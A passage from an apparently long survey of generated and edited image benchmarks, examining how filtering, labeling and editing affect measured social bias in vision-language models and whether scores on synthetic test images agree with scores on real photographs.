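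The errors were also uneven. When the prompt asked for a Middle Eastern woman, 12 of 100 pictures did not show a woman, compared with 1 to 5 for women of the other races. The annotators found no errors of race, which is surprising because people often disagree about race even in photographs. This would be easier to explain if the annotators had seen the prompt and only had to confirm that the picture matched it.

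Images in a set can differ in other ways even when the person in each one is labeled correctly. For "football player", Stable Diffusion drew White, Black and Latino people as American football players, but Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people as soccer players. A model biased toward one sport would therefore appear to be biased toward some races.

### Generated people in real places

Howard's team also tried to vary religion, but Stable Diffusion's images of Christians, atheists and agnostics were almost identical, and the other groups differed mainly by race. A later dataset instead uses the background to indicate religion. According to *Cultural counterfactuals*, a summary by Thoughtworks, the technology company behind the dataset, an image editor inserted generated people into photographs of places of worship, national settings and homes. The same person might appear in a church, a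 mosque and a synagogue. The final set has 59,827 images.

In these images, the background label describes a real place, such as a home whose owners reported their income. The labels for the person's race, age and gender come from a prompt, and a VLM (Qwen2.5-VL) checked them before the editor inserted the person.

After the edit, CLIP checked that the person and the place still resembled their sources. Another program then removed the person, and Qwen2.5-VL had to identify the background. If a picture failed, the editor tried again up to 25 times, then repeated the process with up to four new backgrounds. This kept over 98% of the data.

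Replacing the background can introduce selection bias even though every income label is true. If Qwen2.5-VL classifies a poor family's home as middle-class, the procedure replaces it with one that looks poor. The low-income homes in the dataset will therefore tend to look poorer than real low-income homes, and they may affect models' outputs more strongly.

Thoughtworks describes a manual review of 100 randomly chosen images, apparently for each type of background, but its summary gives no accuracy figure. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026), four of the tested models recognised 75% to 86% of the religious settings, and two others only 52% to 58%. Without a score from the human review, it is hard to tell how much of the error is due to weak models and how much to unclear pictures.

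The same study found that several models' guesses about people's values matched surveys less well when the person looked Middle Eastern. To rule out poor editing as the cause, Howard, Su and Fraser measured how closely the inserted people resembled their source pictures. Average CLIP similarity was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 0.910, compared with 0.890 to 0.909 for the other groups. These scores show that the editor preserved the generated people, but they do not measure whether viewers would see those people as Middle Eastern or as stereotypes.

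### Keeping the faces that fit

A filter that keeps only people whom annotators or a classifier readily assign to a group favours those who fit the stereotype of that group. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, show which faces these are likely to be. They trained a classifier on each of four race-labelled sets of face photographs, then measured how well the four classifiers agreed about people from eight ethnic groups.

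| Region | Higher agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Lower agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the exact values are uncertain, but the differences are large. A filter that required these classifiers to agree would keep most of the Icelanders and discard many of the Sardinians. Among people annotators had labelled White, the classifiers agreed most often about those with blond hair.

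Such a filter can change the measured bias even if every label is correct. Suppose half of the generated faces in a group look stereotypical, and a model recommends salaries 10% below average for those faces and 2% below for the rest. The average penalty is 6%. If the filter keeps 90% of the stereotypical faces and 30% of the others, three quarters of the remaining faces are stereotypical and the average penalty rises to 8%.

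Liang and colleagues' filter had a similar effect on gender. They removed pictures that annotators rated as clearly fake, and they list men with hairstyles more typical of women among the four main reasons for high fakeness ratings. The effect on their results was probably small, because this step removed less than 3% of the pairs. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, if CLIP classifies even one short-haired woman as a man, the filter removes all twelve pictures in her set.

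Filtering can also hide bias. In the pictures that Howard's team examined, Stable Diffusion never produced a male midwife or maid. A set without a recognisable man can't pass the gender check, so the occupations with the strongest gender stereotypes are the most likely to be filtered out. Filtering left 158 of the original 260 occupations.

There is some direct evidence that the choice of pictures changes a bias score. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided fully generated pictures because these may differ from real ones or carry over the generator's biases. They started with 48 photographs of people at work and used Google's Nano Banana Pro to edit each face into ten versions, one for each combination of five races and two genders. The edits were meant to leave the body, clothes and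 background unchanged.

Editing only the face can leave a woman's face on a man's body. When models guessed salaries, the gap between men and women was about a third larger in pictures where the edit had changed the person's gender than where it hadn't. Filtering out the mismatched pictures would have lowered the measured gap by about 13%.

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of facial expressions, which the editor had unintentionally changed in 12.1% of the pictures. They had asked models which of two people they would rather approach for directions. Excluding the pictures with changed expressions shifted the groups' win rates by about seven percentage points on average, though the overall pattern stayed similar. Chen and colleagues treat both checks as evidence that their results are robust, which is reasonable for the direction of the bias but less so for its size.

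As a check on the labels, GPT-4o identified race and gender in some of the pictures. Its answers matched the intended gender every time and the intended race 97.9% of the time. A model can therefore easily classify the edited faces, but that would also be true if the editor had drawn stereotypes, although the prompt told it to avoid them.

Features unrelated to gender can also affect the results. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) made small changes to photographs, such as shifting the colours or covering random objects, and found that measured gender bias was highly sensitive to them. They didn't study human filtering or generated faces. But if changes this small affect measured bias, filtering that keeps mostly clear, well-lit pictures could plausibly affect it too.

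### Whose perception counts

Perceived race may be the right thing to measure in studies of discrimination. A landlord who rejects an applicant after seeing a photograph acts on the applicant's appearance, whatever their ancestry. Khan and Fu cite a similar argument by Hanna and colleagues that researchers can't ignore racial categories because people are affected by the category others think they belong to. On this view, it matters little that a generated face has no true ethnicity, because the landlord wouldn't have known a real applicant's either.

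People differ in how they perceive race. Khan and Fu review studies in which annotators' own racial identity affected how they classified others, and in which observers agreed less about people who were neither White nor Black. They also cite a study that found more agreement about lighter-skinned people than darker-skinned ones. The label of a generated face can therefore depend on who annotated it.

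Suppose that 80% of people in one country would call a certain face Middle Eastern, but only 40% in another would. A majority of nine annotators would give it that label 98% of the time in the first country and 27% of the time in the second. Hiring more annotators in either country would make that country's label more predictable, but it would also make the two countries' labels more likely to differ.

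Neither panel is wrong, so the makers of a benchmark have to decide whose perception matters for their purpose. For a model that screens tenants in Brazil, that means asking people in Brazil to label the faces. If the makers publish each annotator's answers and background along with the majority label, others can check whether the measured bias holds for a different group of annotators.

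## Dataset Interfaces and LANCE: checking generated test sets against photographs

Even if every label in a generated test set is right, its scores may not predict how models do on photographs. In ImageNet-D's pool, for example, CLIP did much better on the unselected generated images than on ImageNet's photographs. Researchers who say that generated images agree with real ones can mean three different things:

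- Accuracy: a model that gets 80% of the generated images right also gets about 80% of comparable photographs right.
- Ranking: models that do better on the generated images also do better on the photographs.
- Effect of a change: moving an object to a new background, for instance, costs a model as many points on generated images as on photographs.

A test set can agree with photographs in one of these ways but not the others. Suppose a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 70% when the background in photographs of dogs changes from a lawn to snow, and from 95% to 85% when it changes in generated images. Accuracy on the generated images is 15 points too high, but the drop is the same 10 points.

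Filtering can also change the ranking of models. In the invented example below, half of the generated images show an animal clearly, half show it partly hidden, and all are labeled correctly. Reviewers keep 90% of the clear images and 30% of the partly hidden ones, so three quarters of the kept images are clear.

| Model | Photographs | Clear generated images | Partly hidden generated images | All generated images | Kept images |
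|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| B | 76% | 98% | 70% | 84% | 91% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 60% | 70% | 75% |

Before filtering, every model's accuracy is 8 to 10 points higher on the generated images than on the photographs, but the models rank in the same order. After filtering, B ranks above A because the reviewers removed most of the images on which A does better. Rechecking the labels wouldn't reveal that filtering had changed the ranking.

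### Dataset Interfaces: a new word for each class

Two studies from 2023 tried to change one thing about an image while keeping everything else as it was in ImageNet. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) found that naming the class in a prompt wasn't enough to match ImageNet's images. Stable Diffusion nearly always generated an empty plate when prompted for a plate, whereas ImageNet's plates usually have food on them.

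They therefore taught the generator a new word for each class, using a method called Textual Inversion:

1. They paired ImageNet's training photographs of a class with prompts such as "a photo of a S\*", where S\* is a made-up word, or token.
2. The generator represents every word as a list of numbers. They adjusted only the numbers for S\*, over 3,000 steps, so that the word helped the generator recover these photographs from noise. The generator itself stayed the same.
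3. They used the word in new prompts, such as "a photo of a S\* in the grass".

They did this for all 1,000 classes and called the result ImageNet\*. CLIP then filtered the images, comparing each one with a caption for the class ("a photo of a plate") and one for the setting ("a photo in the grass"). They set the threshold for each class so that 80% of ImageNet's validation photographs passed. To set the threshold for each setting, they looked at a few images at different levels of similarity and chose the lowest level at which all of them showed the setting.

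About 80% of the images set in grass passed both filters, compared with 48% of those set in rain and 30% of those meant to include a person. Of the images without a special setting, 92.6% passed. Only 80% of the photographs would have passed, so by CLIP's measure the generated images were more typical of their class than real ones. The filter then removed the least typical generated images, which probably made the remaining ones even easier to classify.

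Five Mechanical Turk workers checked each grid of 48 images, ticking those that contained a given class or showed a given setting. The images came from ImageNet\*, the Bing search engine, the LAION collection and ImageNet itself. Workers found both the class and the setting more often in the generated ImageNet\* images than in Bing's. LAION's images did about as well on the setting but more often lacked the object. The CLIP filter raised the rates for both class and setting.

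This study compares how often generated images and photographs show what they should, but not how models score on them. The workers answered the same kind of confirmatory question as ImageNet's annotators, so they may have accepted some images that only nearly matched the label.

The plate images show why scores need a separate check. A ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of the plates that Stable Diffusion drew in grass from an ordinary prompt. The labels were correct, since the pictures did show plates in grass, but the plates were also empty, and the missing food lowered accuracy more than the grass did. With the learned word for "plate", accuracy fell from 90% to 75% when the plates moved to grass, and to 6% when they were empty.

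To confirm this, Vendrow and colleagues photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass. This directly tests whether the change has the same effect in reality, but one kind of object isn't enough to show whether grass lowers accuracy by 15 points on real photographs. For each of the 23 settings in their benchmark, they measured the drop in accuracy from ordinary generated images to generated images in that setting. This comparison removes any difficulty that all the generated images share, but it doesn't show that the drop would be equally large on real photographs.

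### LANCE: editing the caption, then the picture

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, edited existing photographs instead of generating new ones. They used 15 ImageNet classes for which models tend to rely on context, such as dog sled. A program made the edits in five steps:

1. A captioning model described the photograph, for example as "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table".
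2. A language model changed one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (such as a painting instead of a photo). The researchers had trained it on about 600 examples.
3. A filter removed edits that were too close in meaning to the class name, because these might change the label, or to the words they replaced.
4. Stable Diffusion redrew the photograph to fit the new caption. To keep the rest of the picture similar, the program first found internal values from which the generator could reproduce the original.
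5. CLIP checked that the picture had changed in the same way as the caption and matched the new caption better than the old one.

This produced 781 edited images. Fifteen people from outside the project rated 50 of them, ten for each kind of edit.

| Question | Average rating | Lowest-rated kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image look real? (1 to 5) | 4.2 | Medium, 3.9 |
| Did the edit succeed? (1 to 5) | 3.7 | Background, 3.3 |
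| Are all the changes relevant to the edit? (1 to 5) | 4.5 | Background, 4.4 |
| Is the original label still plausible? (yes or no) | 95% yes | Medium and background, 93% |

Background edits affected the models most but were also the least successful, because the generator sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture. Part of their effect may therefore come from something other than the background.

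Even if 95% of the edited images still show their class, label errors could account for a substantial part of the accuracy drop in the main comparison, where four models lost between 4.2 and 8.0 points. A model that would have got 80% of the other 5% right loses 4 points through wrong labels alone. Label errors could therefore explain about two thirds of ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop (from 79.9% to 74.0%) and all of ConvNeXt's 4.2-point drop, but only about a third of CLIP's 8.0-point drop.

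Prabhu and colleagues consider failed edits too rare to confound their results much. With only 50 rated images, though, the true rate of lost labels could be well below or well above 5%. The program also produced more edits for some classes, such as swimming caps, than for others, such as hockey pucks, so part of the change in average accuracy may reflect a different mix of classes.

The study's best control was to run the original photographs through the generator without editing them. The four models' accuracy on these reconstructions was within 0.4 points of their accuracy on the originals, so Stable Diffusion's redrawing alone hardly affected the scores. Makers of other edited benchmarks could use the same control to measure how much their editor's redrawing affects scores.

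But the method had adjusted each reconstruction to match its original closely, while an edit generates new content and could introduce flaws that the reconstructions lack. Prabhu and colleagues found, for example, that a ResNet-50 was less likely to recognise a dog sled when an edit replaced the huskies with schnauzers. Real photographs of schnauzers pulling a sled would show whether the breed alone has that effect.

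### Comparing rankings across many models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare models' results on generated and real images. In the largest, *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested 24 face recognition models on 12 generated datasets and 7 real ones. They compared the datasets' rankings of the models using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

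The correlation, averaged over four error measures and the seven real sets, was 0.87 for the two best generated sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face. It was 0.03 for SynMulti-PIE and −0.52 for ControlFace10k, although researchers designed both for evaluation. In ControlFace10k, pictures of supposedly different people looked too much alike.

MorphFace also shows that a test set can rank models well and still misstate their error rates. At the strictest setting, a system must not accept any stranger as a match, and its score is the share of genuine matches it then rejects. Scores on MorphFace differed from those on the real sets by 24 percentage points on average, but the rankings had a correlation of 0.79. Rankings on the real sets correlated no better with one another at this setting (0.58 to 0.78).

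These labels came from the identities the generators were supposed to draw, whereas Liang and colleagues labelled face pairs by vote. A high correlation with results on photographs of known people is evidence that the labels were good enough for ranking models. However, the 24 models ranged from old, weak systems to strong ones, and such a mix is easier to rank than models of similar strength. Some had also trained on faces from Vec2Face's generator, which may have raised their scores on that set.

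Training a classifier on a generator's images can make test images from the same generator very easy for it to classify. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a ResNet-50 trained on images from the Qwen generator correctly classified 97.9% of further images from that generator but only 9.9% of real test images.

*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 VLMs on questions about manual work, such as reading a tape measure. For each of three questions, the correlation between the models' rankings on synthetic and real images was at least 0.63. That is well above chance, but many models could still rank differently on the two sets. A 3D program rendered the synthetic images from known measurements, so they avoid the labelling problems of images from a generative model. The study therefore doesn't show how well human filtering would solve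 those problems.

### The same ranking in one test, a different one in the next

In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) examined a human-filtered test set that measures how well models find road debris in drone images. Google's Nano Banana Pro added debris to real drone images. A model screened the results, a person reviewed each remaining image, an annotator drew boxes around the debris and another person checked the boxes. The researchers compared the resulting 200 images with 76 real ones from a separate collection.

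They also tested four other models on finding cars, bicycles and similar objects, using 446 images from a different generator and 1,610 real images from VisDrone, a public collection of drone pictures. Both measures in the table combine finding the right objects with avoiding false detections, but the two tests use different scales.

| Test | Model | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
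| Road debris | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Road debris | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 |
| Road debris | LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| Road debris | Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 |
| Traffic | Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| Traffic | RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| Traffic | YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| Traffic | YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

For road debris, every score was lower on the generated images, but the models' ranking stayed the same. Only Gemini's lead over each of the other three was statistically clear on both sets, so the order of those three could be partly due to chance. Rex-Omni drew about ten boxes per generated image where there was no labelled debris, compared with two per real image. It may have mistaken more of the generated road surface for debris, or the generator may have drawn debris that the annotators missed, though the second person was supposed to catch that.

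In the traffic test, the best model on real images came last on the generated ones. This is weaker evidence against generated images than it seems, because only 2.2 points separated the four models on the real images, and Zhi and colleagues report no margin of error for this test. The scenes also differed, with the generated images including fires, street vending and illegal fishing, while the real ones came from a general traffic collection. The ranking might also have reversed on real photographs of the scenes in the generated set.

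Smaller comparisons also found stable rankings. According to *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), models did worse on 50 synthetic street scenes than on 50 photographs, but their order didn't change.

### Matching the inputs

Scores on two unrelated image collections can differ because of the collections' content as well as the generator, and matching the images reduces this problem. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark about everyday culture, compared images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with photographs that people had selected. Models scored 1.7% lower on the generated images. This suggests that average accuracy is similar on both kinds of image, but individual models' scores can rise or fall without changing the average.

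Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) matched individual inputs for a different kind of test. *MDMR-Bench* tests image generators that combine several reference pictures, for example by putting a person from one picture into clothes from another. They took 100 cases with only real reference pictures, used a model to caption each picture, and had Nano Banana Pro generate a replacement from the caption. Then they gave both versions of each case to Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0, and Gemini-3-Pro judged the results.

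The table shows Nano Banana Pro's lead over Seedream 5.0 in percentage points. A negative number means that Seedream was ahead.

| What the judge assessed | Real inputs | Generated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 3.49 | 4.40 |
| Matching the reference pictures | 11.23 | 12.31 |
| Arranging the elements plausibly | −4.43 | −1.99 |
| Avoiding unrequested changes | 6.81 | 4.25 |
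| Image quality | 3.30 | −0.34 |
| Overall | 4.08 | 4.28 |

The overall lead changed by 0.20 points, but the leads on individual criteria changed by up to 3.6 points, and the two generators' ranking on image quality reversed. These changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score, which might not happen with other generators or other weights.

The experiment also covers only two generators, one of which produced the replacement inputs, and the only judge was a model from the same company as that generator. Zheng and colleagues report no margin of error for the comparison. The result is relevant to using generated reference pictures in this benchmark, but it isn't evidence about how VLMs recognise or count things in generated images.

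There is less evidence on whether a change has the same effect in generated images as in photographs. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares models' accuracy on images degraded by a program with their accuracy on photographs taken in bad conditions, such as fog or snow. The correlations range from 0.69 to 0.86, so models that do better on one kind of image tend to do better on the other. But this doesn't show that artificial fog lowers a model's accuracy as much as real fog does. Testing that would require photographs of the same streets in clear weather and in fog, plus a generated foggy version of each clear photograph.

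### When there are hardly any photographs

Makers of a benchmark with five-legged mammals can't collect a matching set of photographs, because animals born with extra legs are too rare and the extra leg seldom looks like the others. A model's accuracy on real five-legged dogs also matters little in practice. The important question is whether the extra leg itself causes the errors, and there are several partial ways to test that.

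One check is to compare how accurately a model counts legs in generated images and photographs of ordinary four-legged dogs. If it does as well on the generated images, the generated style alone isn't the problem. To control for the editing as well, researchers can have the editor redraw the four-legged dogs, as Wang and colleagues did with some of their ordinary images.

Removing a leg is easier to check, because many real dogs have three legs after an amputation. Researchers could photograph such dogs, generate images of three-legged dogs of the same breeds in similar poses, and compare how much accuracy each model loses on the photographs and on the generated images, relative to four-legged dogs. Similar losses would make the results for five legs more credible, though adding a leg may cause different editing errors from removing one.

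Researchers can also build the rare object and photograph it. *BYO-Eval* (2025) used synthetic images of one to eight chess pieces and reproduced the scenes with real pieces. Most models performed similarly on both. Researchers could glue a fifth leg onto a toy dog and photograph it, so that the number of legs is known. Because the dog is a toy, the fair comparisons are with generated pictures of the same toy and with photographs of it without the extra leg.

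If none of this is practical, a second generator can at least show whether the results depend on the first one's style. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) redrew 45 of its unusual, cartoon-like test items more realistically with GPT-4o, and the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed by no more than 2.2 points. Two generators can share a weakness, such as drawing extra legs too faintly, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with photographs. Images drawn by code, like VLMBias's game boards, avoid that weakness but look even less like photographs.
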